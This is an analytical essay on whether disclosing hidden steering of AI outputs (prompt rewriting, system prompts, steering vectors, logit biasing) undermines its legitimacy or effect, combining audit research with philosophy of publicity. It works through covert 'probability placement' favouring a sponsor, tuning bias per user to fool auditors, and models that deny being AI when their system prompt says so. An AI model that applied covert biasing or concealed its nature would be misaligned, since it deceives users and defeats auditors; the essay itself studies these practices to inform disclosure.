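# Does disclosing the hidden steering of AI outputs undermine its legitimacy or its effect?

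## What hidden steering is and what disclosure could undermine

Hidden steering is any change an AI product's provider makes to prompts, instructions, model choice or generation that shapes the output without the user seeing it. Providers steer to make pictures look better, keep answers lawful, reduce computing costs or stop misuse. Anyone deciding whether to disclose steering has to ask whether the provider could defend it in public and whether it would still work once people knew about it. Disclosure can strengthen its legitimacy while weakening its effect, or the reverse.

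Suppose a user opens an image app and types a prompt (the text that tells an AI model what to do) asking for "a picture of a doctor". Before the prompt reaches the image model, a language model expands it to something like "a photograph of a middle-aged South Asian woman in a white coat, standing in a bright hospital corridor, soft morning light". The user sees the picture but not the expanded prompt. Someone at the company has decided that short prompts produce dull pictures and that the app should not always show doctors as white men.

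This is prompt rewriting, in which a system automatically changes the user's request before it reaches the model that produces the output. It is an ordinary feature of image products. In OpenAI's developer guide *Image generation*, the sample request is for a gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf. The revised prompt puts the scarf on the otter, though the original left open which animal wore it, and adds that both animals are "cute and friendly". In Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*, the rewriter expands an 18-word request for a raccoon in a top hat to more than a hundred words and adds a bow tie. The diverse doctors have a precedent too. DALL-E 3, an image model that Microsoft retired in March 2026, had a rewriting step aimed at "more diverse and higher-quality images", according to Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*.

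A system prompt, by contrast, leaves the user's words unchanged and adds standing instructions from the developer or provider ahead of the user's message. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) illustrates how these instructions take precedence over the user's request with an example in which the system prompt forbids copyrighted content, the user asks for Mario and Luigi, and the model refuses. The two methods are often used together. In the doctor app, the language model that lengthens the user's prompt presumably has a system prompt with instructions to add detail and vary the people.

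The terms "nudge" and "default" come from an older debate about governments and employers. A nudge is a change in how options are presented that predictably alters choices without removing any option or making one much harder or more expensive to choose. The standard example is a school cafeteria that puts the healthy food early in the line, because students tend to take what they meet first. *The Ethics of Nudge* (Bovens, 2008) takes this example from the economist Richard Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein. A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. Google Cloud's rewriter is a default for developers, who get it on certain models unless they switch it off. Microsoft's DALL-E 3 rewriter had no off switch, so it was a fixed part of the service, though the difference hardly matters to a user who doesn't know a default exists.

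A nudge works by influencing what a person chooses, as when someone takes the carrots because they see them first. Lengthening the doctor prompt is mostly not a nudge, because it changes the output directly rather than through the user's choice. The best-known claim about disclosure and effect, Bovens's remark that such techniques "work best in the dark", is about nudges, so applying it to prompt rewriting requires further argument.

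### Being justified and seeming justified

"Legitimacy" has two meanings, which Buchanan and Keohane (2006) distinguish in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* for bodies such as the World Trade Organization. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe it does. In AI products, steering has normative legitimacy if those who steer are justified in doing so, and sociological, or perceived, legitimacy if the people affected accept it as justified.

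Applying the concept of legitimacy to an image app stretches it, because the app issues no commands and its users can close it. But Buchanan and Keohane had already loosened the concept to fit institutions that mostly do not coerce anyone, and the distinction still applies here even if "the right to rule" does not.

They also observe that people who disagree about whether the World Trade Organization is legitimate are typically disagreeing about whether it has the right to rule, not about what anyone believes. Similarly, a user who is furious to learn that an app altered her words is complaining that the company had no right to do it, and polling other users wouldn't settle whether she is correct. A backlash therefore shows that the company has lost perceived legitimacy, but not whether the steering was justified. The critics may be right, or they may have misunderstood what the app does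 or disliked one picture it produced.

Silence is even weaker evidence of acceptance, because people who don't know about a rewrite have not accepted it. In the survey of 109 users by Neumann and colleagues, 43.1% knew that system prompts existed, 45% had suspected something of the kind and 11.9% had no idea. These were keen users, with 44% using AI daily or more, so the general public may well know less. About 89% wanted at least some transparency about system prompts, but wanting to see the instructions doesn't mean thinking they are unjustified. Some 73% also accepted that publishing them carries a real security risk.

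Some theorists don't sharply separate the two senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) contrasts the sociologist Max Weber, for whom legitimacy consists in people's belief in a system of authority, with the political theorist David Beetham, for whom power is legitimate when "it can be justified in terms of their beliefs". On Beetham's view, a backlash deserves more attention. If most users believe that nobody should change their words without telling them, the hidden rewrite fails by their own standard, even if no one complains. This seems right as far as it goes, because the reasons objectors give bear on whether the steering is justified, although their number alone does not.

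Disclosure therefore undermines the two kinds of legitimacy in different ways. It can destroy acceptance, but it can rarely make justified steering unjustified, since a good reason for varying the doctors is still a good reason after the company has stated it. More often, disclosure reveals that the steering lacked a justification all along. This is the idea behind publicity tests, which ask whether a policy could be, or has been, openly stated to the people it affects and defended to them. If the concealment was itself the wrong, disclosure may even repair it.

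Legality is a separate question from legitimacy. In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which developers who steer outputs toward objectives that users don't expect are likely committing deception, according to a critic, Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*. A practice might meet that standard and still be hard to defend, or fail it and still be defensible.

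### Three effects that disclosure might weaken

Whether steering "still works" depends on what it was for. The doctor example contains at least three possible answers.

Disclosing the steering does not have to change the output. If the app now shows the line "We added details to your request" under each picture, the image model still receives the long sentence, because the notice goes only to the user's screen. Apart from the usual randomness of image generation, the user gets the same doctor with or without the notice.

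Disclosure may change the user's next request. A user who knows about the rewriting might type "an elderly male doctor, pencil sketch, plain background", or look for a way to turn the feature off. How well this works depends on the product. In a post on OpenAI's forum titled *API Image Generation in Dall-E-3 changes my original prompt without my permission*, a developer who found the revised picture too elaborate described asking again with the sentence "Do not revise my prompt" added. It made no difference. On Google Cloud, a developer can stop the rewriting by setting one parameter to "false", though the company warns that picture quality may suffer. Disclosure weakens the effect on later outputs only where informed users can act on what they know.

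Steering can also affect the beliefs or choices of the person who looks at the picture or reads the answer. The company may hope that varied doctors will widen people's idea of who practises medicine. A viewer who learns that the variety was deliberate might discount it, or might feel reactance, which is resistance to a perceived pressure on one's freedom to choose. The worry about nudges does apply to this effect. Bovens argues that people who learn of such a mechanism tend to correct for it. His example is car buyers who add an expensive radio on the day they buy the car but would never pay that price a day later. Once someone points this out, they typically don't buy the radio, though Bovens allows that some may decide it is worth the money after all.

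Whether disclosure weakens or strengthens steering is therefore an empirical question, and disclosure does not always weaken it. In the second of two experiments in *Transparent by choice* (2022), participants chose how long a research study to take part in, with one length preselected. 44.4% kept the preselected option when they got no explanation of it, and 71.4% kept it when the organisers appeared to explain its purpose voluntarily. Participants had little at stake, since they received the same payment whichever length they chose. The result shows that a default can keep its effect when disclosed, but it does not show that a chatbot's bias would.

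A complication specific to AI outputs is that they can reach people other than the user. If the user puts the picture of the doctor on a clinic's poster, patients in the waiting room see the picture but not the notice, so disclosing the steering to the user doesn't change its effect on them.

The remaining effect is on someone trying to get round a restriction. Suppose the app's rewriter also deletes the names of real people, so that nobody can make a picture of an actual surgeon endorsing a diet pill. (Microsoft's rewriter had similar guidance, meant partly to reduce requests for public figures.) If users know that names are deleted, a determined forger will describe the surgeon's face instead. Neumann and colleagues list preventing users from identifying and circumventing safety mechanisms as one legitimate purpose of secrecy. That purpose justifies hiding the deletion of names but not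 the hospital corridor, which nobody has a motive to evade, even though the same rewriting step may produce both changes.

### Announcing the policy and announcing each use

A provider can disclose steering in general or each time it happens. Policy-level disclosure is a public statement that the provider uses a kind of steering, such as a help page that says "we lengthen short image requests and vary the people in them". Notice in the moment is a message, shown when the steering happens, that the app has steered this request or this answer. Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, makes the same distinction for public policy, between disclosing the general use of nudges in public records and a "here-and-now approach".

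The distinction goes back to Bovens, who calls disclosure of a general practice "type interference transparency" and disclosure of each instance "token interference transparency". In his example, a government splices subliminal pictures of happy carrot-eaters into a television programme. Even if the government announced the general practice, Thaler and Sunstein would still object, because no viewer could ever catch a particular image at work. Bovens concludes that a general announcement is not enough, but he does not ask for a sign beside every cafeteria tray, because he thinks the signs would spoil the effect. He requires only that a watchful person could in principle spot each instance, which is possible with the arrangement of food in a cafeteria but not with subliminal pictures.

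The doctor app, as first described, looks more like the carrots. A user cannot tell from the picture whether the corridor came from the company's added words or from the image model's own tendencies. If she ran the request fifty times, she might notice a pattern and infer the policy, but she still would not know what happened to any one request. A button that displayed the full prompt would meet Bovens's condition and would take little work to add. OpenAI already returns the revised prompt to developers along with the finished picture, and Google Cloud does so when the original prompt has fewer than 30 words. Developers may or may not pass it on to the person who typed the request.

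Policy-level disclosure also comes in degrees. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a published framework for how the company wants its models to behave, including a commitment never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully match the framework, so readers learn what the company intends but have to check what the models do. Anthropic's *System prompts* page gives one version of the core instructions for each current Claude model. That version applies in some chats with web search turned off, and Anthropic acknowledges on the page that other chats use versions it does not publish. A company can also disclose a policy while hiding every use of it. Anthropic announced a restriction in the technical report on its Claude Fable 5 model but hid each use of it. Objections then led the company to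 make the restriction visible, Fortune (2026) reported.

The level of disclosure matters most for the forger. He can learn from a help page that the app deletes some names, but with a notice on each picture he can check whether his latest attempt got through and keep trying until one does.

### Legitimacy and effect side by side

Disclosure can undermine the legitimacy of hidden steering, its effect, both or neither. According to Michaelsen, research on nudges makes the same distinction, with some measurements of what people choose after a disclosure and others of what they think of the nudge. The examples in the table are invented.

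| | Effect kept | Effect lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Legitimacy kept** | The app announces that it adds lighting and background to short requests. Users find this reasonable, and the pictures look as they did before. | The app publishes the list of words it deletes to prevent forged medical badges. Users approve of the aim, and forgers switch to other words. |
| **Legitimacy lost** | The app admits that it puts a sponsor's logo on every doctor's coat. Users object, and the company has no good answer, but the logo still appears. | A health chatbot admits that it lists a sponsor's clinic first. Readers object, with reason, and book elsewhere. |

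The two senses of legitimacy go together in these examples, which keeps the table simple. In real products they may not, because users might reject a rewrite that the company can justify, or not mind one that it can't. Someone using the table on a real product should therefore fill it in separately for each sense of legitimacy and each intended effect of the steering.

A provider assessing disclosure would naturally start by establishing what its product does, since a published policy may cover only some chats, and a rewrite that nobody has seen is hard to judge. It would then choose a publicity test, preferably before anyone knows how users will react, so that it isn't tempted to pick a test the product would pass. It would apply that test to the steering as it actually operates. After that, it can predict the effect of disclosure from existing experiments, then measure the effect in the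 product itself, where the stakes and the users may differ from those in the experiments. The provider needs these results to decide what to disclose, to whom and when.

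## Establishing what a product does to prompts and answers

Suppose a bakery owner asks a chat assistant, "Which accounting program should I use?", and it recommends Tallybook, a product invented for this example. The preference may come from training, or the provider may have introduced it at any of eight points between the question and the answer. A preference learned from web pages needs a different defence from one a sponsor paid for, so the provider has to find the source before defending it.

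### From the question to the answer

A language model might first rewrite the prompt, turning the bakery question into "Recommend accounting software for a small food business, comparing price and ease of use". The rewrite is text, so the system can store or return it. In OpenAI's image tools, the chat model writes the revised prompt that developers get back. DALL-E 3 also returned its rewritten prompts, but Microsoft warned that the same request could be rewritten differently each time. A provider therefore needs the stored rewrite as well as the rewriter's instructions to know what happened to a particular request.

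The system then puts the question after the system prompt. Both become part of the context, which is all the text the model reads before answering. Because the system prompt is text, a user can sometimes get the model to repeat it. The system prompt also adds to the number of tokens, the word fragments that models process and providers charge for. Neumann and colleagues point out that a provider can edit a system prompt instantly, without retraining the model, so last month's copy may be out of date. Users who don't know about the prompt may mistake its effects for traits of the model.

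Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the published instructions for one of the company's models, lists six reminders and warnings that Anthropic may send the model during a chat. A classifier (a program that sorts messages into categories) or other conditions can trigger them. Anthropic attaches the reminder for long conversations to the user's message, so the model receives words in the user's turn that the user did not write. The list names these reminders and warnings but does not quote them. Their wording would appear in the provider's record of the conversation, but not necessarily on the user's screen.

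For a question about software, the assistant may also search the web or a private database and add extracts to the context. The provider can steer the answer by choosing which sources to search and how to rank them. Search results have the least authority in the hierarchy that Neumann and colleagues reproduce, so the model should ignore a command hidden in a web page. But if all three reviews in the context praise Tallybook, the model has little other information about it. Citations and borrowed phrases in the answer can reveal which extracts the model used, but not which reviews the search left out.

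The provider also chooses which model answers. In September 2025 OpenAI was testing a router that switched models when a chat turned to sensitive or emotional topics. OpenAI's Nick Turley said that it worked message by message and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder reported that users were not notified. OpenAI (2025) said the routing helped ChatGPT calm conversations and direct people in distress to crisis resources. The provider may keep a record of which model answered, and an attentive user might notice a change in style.

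The remaining three methods add no text. As a model reads, it turns the words into long lists of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is a direction in the space of those numbers. Researchers can find one by comparing the activations for, say, warm and cold replies. Adding a multiple of the difference while the model is running makes its replies warmer. This doesn't change the model's stored parameters, and it puts no instruction in the context for a user to extract. The evidence is in the vector and the code that adds it, which the provider holds.

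A provider can also change a model's behaviour by training a small set of extra parameters while the original ones stay fixed, which engineers call parameter-efficient fine-tuning. The provider can then use the extra parameters for only some requests. This method leaves a file of numbers that nobody can read directly, along with training examples that may show what the provider wanted. Willison (2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic named both steering vectors and this kind of fine-tuning as possible methods for the hidden restriction on Claude Fable 5.

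The last point at which a product can steer an answer is just before each word appears. A language model gives every possible next token a score, converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token. Software can alter the scores before the draw. Some watermarks do this by slightly favouring a pseudorandom set of tokens, so that a detector can later recognise the text. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, cites them as proof that a commercial service can alter probabilities systematically without spoiling the text. The user sees ordinary sentences, and the method uses no hidden prompt that could leak.

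### How a change in probabilities favours one product

Camargo describes this kind of steering with a formula:

served probability of *w* ∝ base probability of *w* × exp(*λs*(*w*))

Here *w* is a possible next word, and its base probability is the one the model gives it without steering. The provider assigns each word a score *s*, and *λ* sets the strength of the steering. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". After the multiplication, the system divides each result by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. When *λ* is zero, exp(0) is 1, so the probabilities don't change.

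Suppose the model would name Tallybook 25% of the time and some rival the other 75%, and treat each name as a single word. The provider sets *λs* to 1 for Tallybook and 0 for every rival. Since exp(1) is *e*, about 2.718, Tallybook's share becomes

0.25*e* / (0.25*e* + 0.75) = 0.680 / 1.430 ≈ 0.48.

Tallybook's share has nearly doubled, but the rivals together get 52%. If there are three rivals and they were equally common before, each falls from 25% to about 17.5%. A suspicious user who asked the question four times in separate chats would see at least one rival about 95% of the time. Setting *λs* to 3 would give Tallybook 87%, and a push that strong is easier to notice.

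Camargo contrasts this with censorship, which sets the probability of a forbidden word to zero and so creates a boundary that users can run into. Camargo calls the commercial version "probability placement", meaning undisclosed commercial influence on the word probabilities of an assistant that appears to give its own judgement. The provider could do this without making the product's name more likely to appear. For example, it could make "reliable" more likely to appear beside Tallybook, or make the assistant mention a rival's drawbacks but omit the same drawbacks in Tallybook. Camargo distinguishes this from proposed "token auctions", in which advertisers bid openly to influence the text of an advertisement.

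A provider might also vary the strength by user, setting a high *λ* for people it judges receptive and a low one for people likely to resist. An auditor with a new account could then measure a smaller bias than the bakery owner gets. All of this is technically feasible, but Camargo presents no evidence that any major provider steers word probabilities for political or commercial ends.

### Why outputs alone cannot locate the cause

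Camargo proves that even an auditor who knows the exact probability of every word the assistant might produce cannot tell whether a bias comes from the model or from a layer added later. The proof constructs two different systems that produce the same probabilities. Test questions reveal less than this auditor knows, no matter how many are asked.

1. Take any base model that gives at least some probability to every word that *Q* allows. Call its probabilities *P*.
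2. Let the provider choose the score *s*(*w*) = (1/*λ*) × log(*Q*(*w*)/*P*(*w*)), with *λ* greater than zero.
3. Put that score into the formula. The *λ* cancels, and *P* × exp(log(*Q*/*P*)) = *P* × *Q*/*P* = *Q*. These probabilities already add up to 1, so the base model with this layer serves exactly *Q*.
4. Now take a second model whose training has given it the probabilities *Q* directly, and add no layer. It also serves *Q*.
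5. Any set of answers is equally probable under both systems, so no number of answers can favour one over the other.

In the bakery case, the first system has a model that names Tallybook 25% of the time and a layer that raises the share to 48%. The second has a model that learned to name it 48% of the time. The recipe in step 2 gives *λs* values of about 0.64 for Tallybook and −0.36 for its rivals, where the example used 1 and 0. The two versions are equivalent because only the gap between the values matters, since adding the same amount to all of them changes nothing once the system has divided by the total.

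The proof depends on being able to give every word any score. A system prompt or a steering vector is less precise and may be unable to reproduce a given pattern exactly. Camargo extends the result to system prompts and steering vectors as a general point about overlapping behaviour, without a separate proof.

Bias can still be detected despite this result. If the auditor can run the same model without the suspected layer, asking each version a couple of hundred questions would clearly show the difference between 25% and 48%. Without a second version, the auditor can ask for "a comparison of Tallybook and its rival", then reverse the names, and check whether the preference persists across many such pairs. These tests measure what the assistant does but don't establish why. Other evidence can make one cause much more likely, as when the bias appears on the day a sponsorship contract begins.

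Finding the cause requires information from inside the system, such as logs or code. Camargo also proposes attestation, in which secure hardware helps prove what software ran. The service would sign a timestamped record containing cryptographic fingerprints of the model, steering policy, sampling settings and code. An auditor could then compare the record with what the provider had declared. A sponsor's layer would pass this check if the provider had declared it, so someone would still have to judge whether the layer is acceptable.

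### What each way of finding out can establish

A provider investigating its own product should begin with its configuration and logs, because they can answer questions that outside tests cannot. Many products, however, run on another company's model. The company that built the bakery assistant can read its own system prompt and search rules, but it cannot directly inspect anything its supplier does to the activations or the word probabilities.

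**Published prompts** show which instructions the provider acknowledges and when it changed them. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared two published versions of Anthropic's instructions and found a long new section against reproducing lyrics. Guidance on ending abusive conversations had disappeared from the published text, yet Willison could still get the model to describe such rules. When asked where they came from, the model replied that they were in a separate block, one of several that the system adds depending on which features are on. The only evidence for this is the model's reply, though some versions of the prompts are unpublished. Anthropic says that updates to the published prompts do not apply to its API, the interface through which developers build their own products, so the published prompts do not show what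 the bakery assistant receives.

**Interface fields** can show what happened to a particular request. A returned prompt is the best outside evidence of rewriting, but it covers no other layer and depends on the provider filling in the field accurately. The token count is cruder but useful. If a developer sends 40 tokens and the service reports 900, something has probably added text. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats such counts as independent evidence that a provider has inserted a system prompt. The count doesn't reveal the content of the added text, and it can't reveal a steering vector, which leaves the count unchanged.

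**Leaks** can expose instructions that a provider chose not to publish. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) is based on a copy from a public collection of leaked prompts. Nobody vouches for such copies, which may be incomplete or partly invented by a model. A copy is more credible if people working separately extract the same wording, or if part of it matches text the provider has published.

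**Comparison runs** are most informative when only one thing changes. On Google Cloud, a developer can send the same image requests with the rewriter on and off, and a consistent difference points to the rewriter. Outsiders rarely have such a switch, so they compare a service with a trusted copy of the model it claims to offer. This can work well for catching a swapped model. The test in *KBF* (2026) compared resellers' services with official ones and caught all 155 substitutions, with no false alarms in 16 control runs.

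Finding the reason for a difference is harder. When Wang and colleagues changed models only by adding a system prompt, two established text-comparison tests wrongly reported a different model in 67% and 53% of cases. Their own test, based on which of several equivalent tools a model picks, such as Gmail or Outlook for sending an email, had an error rate of 7%. In an earlier audit they describe, one of the text tests flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models. The audit established that those 11 services differed from the reference, but an added system prompt might explain some of the differences. The test in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) could tell apart two services that ran the same model at different numerical precision, but the services also belonged to different companies, so either difference might explain the result.

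Honest providers also vary the randomness of word choice and the penalties for repetition, usually without documenting either. *API-TAIL* (2026) therefore adjusts for any shift that affects a whole batch of answers, then counts the individual answers that remain improbable for the claimed model. In tests on services that answered a tenth of 200 requests with a cheaper substitute, the method caught between 33% and 100% of them in the four main settings. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of 26 honest services. It caught none in a further setting where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, so a clean result is only modest evidence that a service is using the model it claims.

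A more basic difficulty in using these audits to look for steering is that they are designed to ignore an added system prompt. Their designers want to catch a provider that sells one model and delivers another, so they count the added prompt as innocent. A service could pass such an audit while its system prompt told the model to recommend Tallybook. Someone looking for a commercial or political slant needs to ask the finished product questions about that slant, using different kinds of account. The results should be dated, because the provider may change the steering without changing the model's name.

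**Audits with inside access** can trace a bias to its source as well as detect it, if the auditor sees the system that actually serves users. Few outsiders have this access. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that many verification techniques assume privileged access that hosted services do not offer.

### Why the model's own account is weak evidence

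The simplest method is to ask the assistant whether anyone has steered its answer. It may be able to quote an instruction in its context, but a steering vector or a change in probabilities leaves no text there to quote. The assistant may also invent an instruction. Even when there is a relevant instruction, the same system prompt may tell the assistant not to disclose it. According to Neumann and colleagues, most platforms' prompts do this.

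Such an order usually works even on a much simpler question, whether the model is an AI. *REALITYTEST* (2026), a benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute, tests whether models say they are AI when asked directly, using questions drawn from 3,152 that people in 49 countries wrote or spoke. The researchers varied the instructions given to the three best performers in text and the three best in speech. With no scenario, the models disclosed that they were AI in 75 to 91% of interactions. With a role to play, such as a bank's customer service agent, they did so in 52 to 78%. When the system prompt told them never to say they were AI, they did so in only 3 to 27%. Adding that one sentence reduced the disclosure rate of Claude Opus 4.6, the best performer, from close to 90% to below 5%.

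The phrasing of the question also mattered, accounting for 26% of the variation in disclosure among the text models, compared with 18% for the choice of model. An auditor who asks only once, in one wording, therefore learns little. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study from the same institute, found the same pattern, with disclosure dropping under role-play and almost disappearing under contrary instructions.

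These figures are about AI identity and come from superseded models, so they don't give the rate at which a current assistant would admit to a hidden instruction. But the models readily state the plain fact that they are AIs when nothing discourages them, and one added sentence was enough to suppress it. A provider that hid an instruction to favour Tallybook could add a similar sentence. The bakery owner should therefore expect a denial whether or not the steering exists. An admission is more useful because it may include wording to look for in the logs or in a leaked prompt.

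## Choosing a publicity test

A provider that has established what its product does still needs a standard for deciding whether it could do the same thing openly. Philosophers have proposed several publicity tests, which differ in what has to be public. Some require only that a good defence of the influence exists, even if nobody ever hears it, while others require that people can notice the influence each time it reaches them. These philosophers wrote mainly about governments, so whether private firms have the same duties is a separate question.

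### Kant and the policy that fails once people know

Immanuel Kant set out the earliest of these tests in an appendix to *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He held that an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if its maxim is incompatible with publicity. A maxim is the principle a person acts on, such as "keep a treaty only while it suits us". Kant argued that if someone has to hide a maxim because announcing it would make everyone resist, the only possible reason for that resistance is that the maxim threatens everyone with injustice.

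In one of Kant's examples, a state has promised to help another but would now endanger its own survival by doing so. The ruler is tempted to argue that he made the promise as sovereign and may break it as an official who answers to his own state. If he published that principle, other states would refuse to ally with him or would unite against him. Kant judged the principle illegitimate because it works only while it is secret.

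A maxim that fails the publicity test is supposed to be unjust, but passing is little evidence that a maxim is just. Kant acknowledged that someone with decisively superior power has no need to hide his plans. A ruler whom nobody can resist loses nothing by announcing that he will execute the leaders of any revolt. But if people announced that they would revolt under certain conditions, in Kant's view, it would be impossible to set up a state at all. He concluded that rebellion is illegitimate, even though he granted that a tyrant who loses his throne suffers no injustice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) concludes that the stronger a despot is, the more of his maxims may pass.

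Just policies can also fail the test, because a plan can depend on secrecy for reasons unrelated to justice. The encyclopedia's example is a police operation against a local mafia. If the police announce the date, the gangsters hide and the operation achieves nothing, but that hardly makes it unjust.

The legal philosopher David Luban suggested a repair, which the encyclopedia calls sound. Self-defeat counts against a maxim only if whatever defeats it rests at least partly on morally justifiable grounds. Other states have good reason to avoid an ally who treats promises as optional, but gangsters have no comparable reason to avoid arrest. Likewise, a provider that hides its steering because users would rightly object differs from one that hides it because forgers would adapt, even though disclosure would spoil both plans. Kant thought his test was easy to apply, but Luban's version is harder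 because anyone using it has to judge whether the objections are justified.

### Sidgwick's secret exceptions

Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, thought that secrecy could sometimes make an action right. Utilitarians judge actions by how much happiness they produce. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), reprinted in part in Pomona College's *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine*, Sidgwick argues that following ordinary rules, such as telling the truth, generally makes people happier. Common opinion treats these rules as absolute. A few careful exceptions might do even more good, but if everyone heard about them, people would make exceptions too freely and weaken the rule. A utilitarian may therefore do quietly, or recommend in private, what it would be wrong to advocate openly.

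Sidgwick thought that only some exceptions needed hiding. He contrasted celibacy with lying, either of which would be a disaster if everyone practised it. Society can openly permit people to stay single, because doing so doesn't weaken most people's wish to marry. Openly permitting people to lie whenever they like would weaken the dislike of lying that keeps it rare. On this argument, secrecy is useful only where public knowledge would destroy whatever makes the exception harmless.

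He went further and wrote that the opinion that secrecy can make an action right should itself "be kept comparatively secret". He called such conclusions paradoxical and admitted that ordinary people reject them. Peter Singer, a present-day utilitarian, accepts a milder version. He argues that if telling people they must make real sacrifices for strangers would lead to worse results than asking for less, we ought to advocate the less demanding morality.

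Bernard Williams called this outlook "Government House utilitarianism", after the official residences of British colonial governors. He objected that it divides a society into an elite who know the real justification for the rules and a majority who live by the rules without knowing it. Even if the rules produce good results, the majority cannot examine or contest the reasons behind them. Kogelmann (2021), in *Secret Government*, describes a kind of publicity, aimed at this problem, that forbids officials to hide the reasons and moral theories behind their policies. A utilitarian official, for example, could not present a recommendation in the language of another theory. Hooker (2010), in *Publicity in morality*, defends a similar requirement for morality in general, under which moral rules must be suitable for teaching and for justifying one's behaviour to others.

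Luban attacked Sidgwick on utilitarian grounds, which may be harder for a utilitarian to answer than an appeal to respect. Secret exceptions can be expected to do good only if the people who make them have better judgment than the people they hide them from. Leaders may be as few as the wise, but whether they are wise depends on how they became leaders. Sidgwick identified a real condition under which secrecy could do good, but he left the people keeping the secret to decide whether it holds.

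### Rawls's publicity condition

The philosopher John Rawls applied publicity to the principles of justice, the standards by which citizens judge their main institutions. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he divided his publicity condition into three levels. At the first, citizens accept the same principles, know that the others accept them too, and have good grounds for believing that their institutions satisfy them. At the second, they share the general beliefs about people and society that support those principles. At the third, the full philosophical justification is available to anyone who wants to study it, though many people never will. For taxation, citizens would know what taxes were supposed to achieve, agree roughly on how to tell whether they achieved it, and be able to look up the argument for pursuing that goal.

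A principle that works only while some people are ignorant of it cannot meet this condition, so Sidgwick's secret exceptions fail. Principles that are too vague to follow or too hard to check also fail, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Rawls's principles of justice govern the distribution of basic goods rather than welfare, partly because nobody can measure welfare accurately enough for citizens to apply a welfare standard. One reason for the condition is autonomy, since people cannot freely endorse constraints they don't understand. Another is stability, since people are more likely to support institutions they can see are just.

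The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that justice can make demands that nobody can check. Suppose a couple ought to share the housework fairly, and the husband says his back hurts too much to wash up. Checking whether he does his share would require knowing how bad the pain is and comparing all the other domestic work each of them has done. Cohen thought that justice still requires a fair division, and that a good-faith effort is enough. This is a good objection to demanding precise verification, but it doesn't support secrecy, because the couple can discuss the rule openly even if they can't measure compliance. Defenders of the publicity condition can reply that checking matters more as the sacrifices people must make grow relative to the benefits.

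Rawls's idea of public reason is a different requirement. It requires people to justify political power only with arguments that all reasonable citizens could be expected to accept. A Christian who opposes abortion may live by her faith, but she must argue for a legal ban on grounds that do not depend on it. A government could satisfy public reason and still act in secret, for instance by tapping phones for reasons of public safety that everyone shares. It could also violate public reason openly, for instance by announcing that it was banning Sunday trading because scripture forbids it.

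Neither idea gives direct guidance on a single default or nudge. The publicity condition concerns the principles of a whole society, and a government could meet it without announcing how it designed every form.

### What "able" and "willing" each add

In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein take from Rawls a simpler principle that does apply to single policies. It rules out any policy that a government "would not be able or willing to defend" to the people it governs. De Marco and Douglas (2023), in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, call this "hypothetical disclosure transparency", because the government must be prepared to explain itself but does not have to announce anything.

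Thaler and Sunstein give a practical and a moral reason for the publicity principle. A government with a policy it cannot defend risks embarrassment or worse if the policy comes to light, and they suggest that those responsible for the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib might have benefited from the principle. More importantly, they argue, such a government fails to respect its citizens and treats them as tools.

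A government is able to defend a policy if it has reasons that stand up to criticism, and willing if it would give its reasons in public. A health minister who has good evidence that needle exchanges save lives, but would deny funding them before an election, is able but unwilling to defend the policy. A ruler who boasts about jailing his critics is willing but not able, at least if ability requires good reasons. Read literally, the principle bans only policies that a government is neither able nor willing to defend, so it would allow the boastful ruler's policy. Thaler and Sunstein can hardly have meant that, since both of their reasons for the principle concern policies that a government "could not defend". Those reasons support requiring a government to be able to defend its policies, but give little support for requiring it to be willing.

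Willingness is still worth checking because officials can easily persuade themselves that some defence exists, but find it harder to believe that they would be happy to present it at a press conference tomorrow. In a later edition, Thaler and Sunstein wrote that officials who nudge should be happy to reveal both their methods and their motives. Unwillingness is a warning rather than proof of a wrong, though, because the minister's needle exchange may be fully justified. The ability to defend a policy publicly bears on its normative legitimacy, whereas willingness often reflects a guess about its perceived legitimacy. Neither depends on whether the policy would still work once disclosed. If Bovens is right that nudges work best when people are unaware of them, defending a nudge in public may weaken it, but the defence can still be sound.

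Bovens's example of subliminal images of people eating carrots is a counterexample to the publicity principle. A government might satisfy the principle by being sincerely able and willing to defend the images, yet Thaler and Sunstein would still object to them. Their own view of the case therefore requires more than that the government be ready to defend its policy.

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, whom De Marco and Douglas quote, want governments to actually inform people of efforts to shape their choices, even if this makes the efforts less effective. Sunstein later adopted a stronger standard too, under which nudges should be visible, open to scrutiny and monitored, often with a public comment period beforehand. Luban defended actual disclosure as an incentive, suggesting that the best way to get officials to choose policies that could withstand publicity is to make it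 more likely that the policies will have to withstand it.

### When a public rule can cover a secret

A duty to announce everything would rule out something most people accept, surprise inspections of restaurant kitchens. Luban (1996), in *The Publicity Principle*, contrasts the Enlightenment's faith in ordinary citizens' judgement with an older view, dating to Plato, that governments need noble lies. Second-order publicity allows a secret if the rule that permits such secrets can be public, which leaves room for some secrets without returning to noble lies. Mokrosinska (2018), in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, quotes the phrase "second order publicity about first order secrecy" from the political theorist Dennis Thompson, who also justified secrecy by its necessity.

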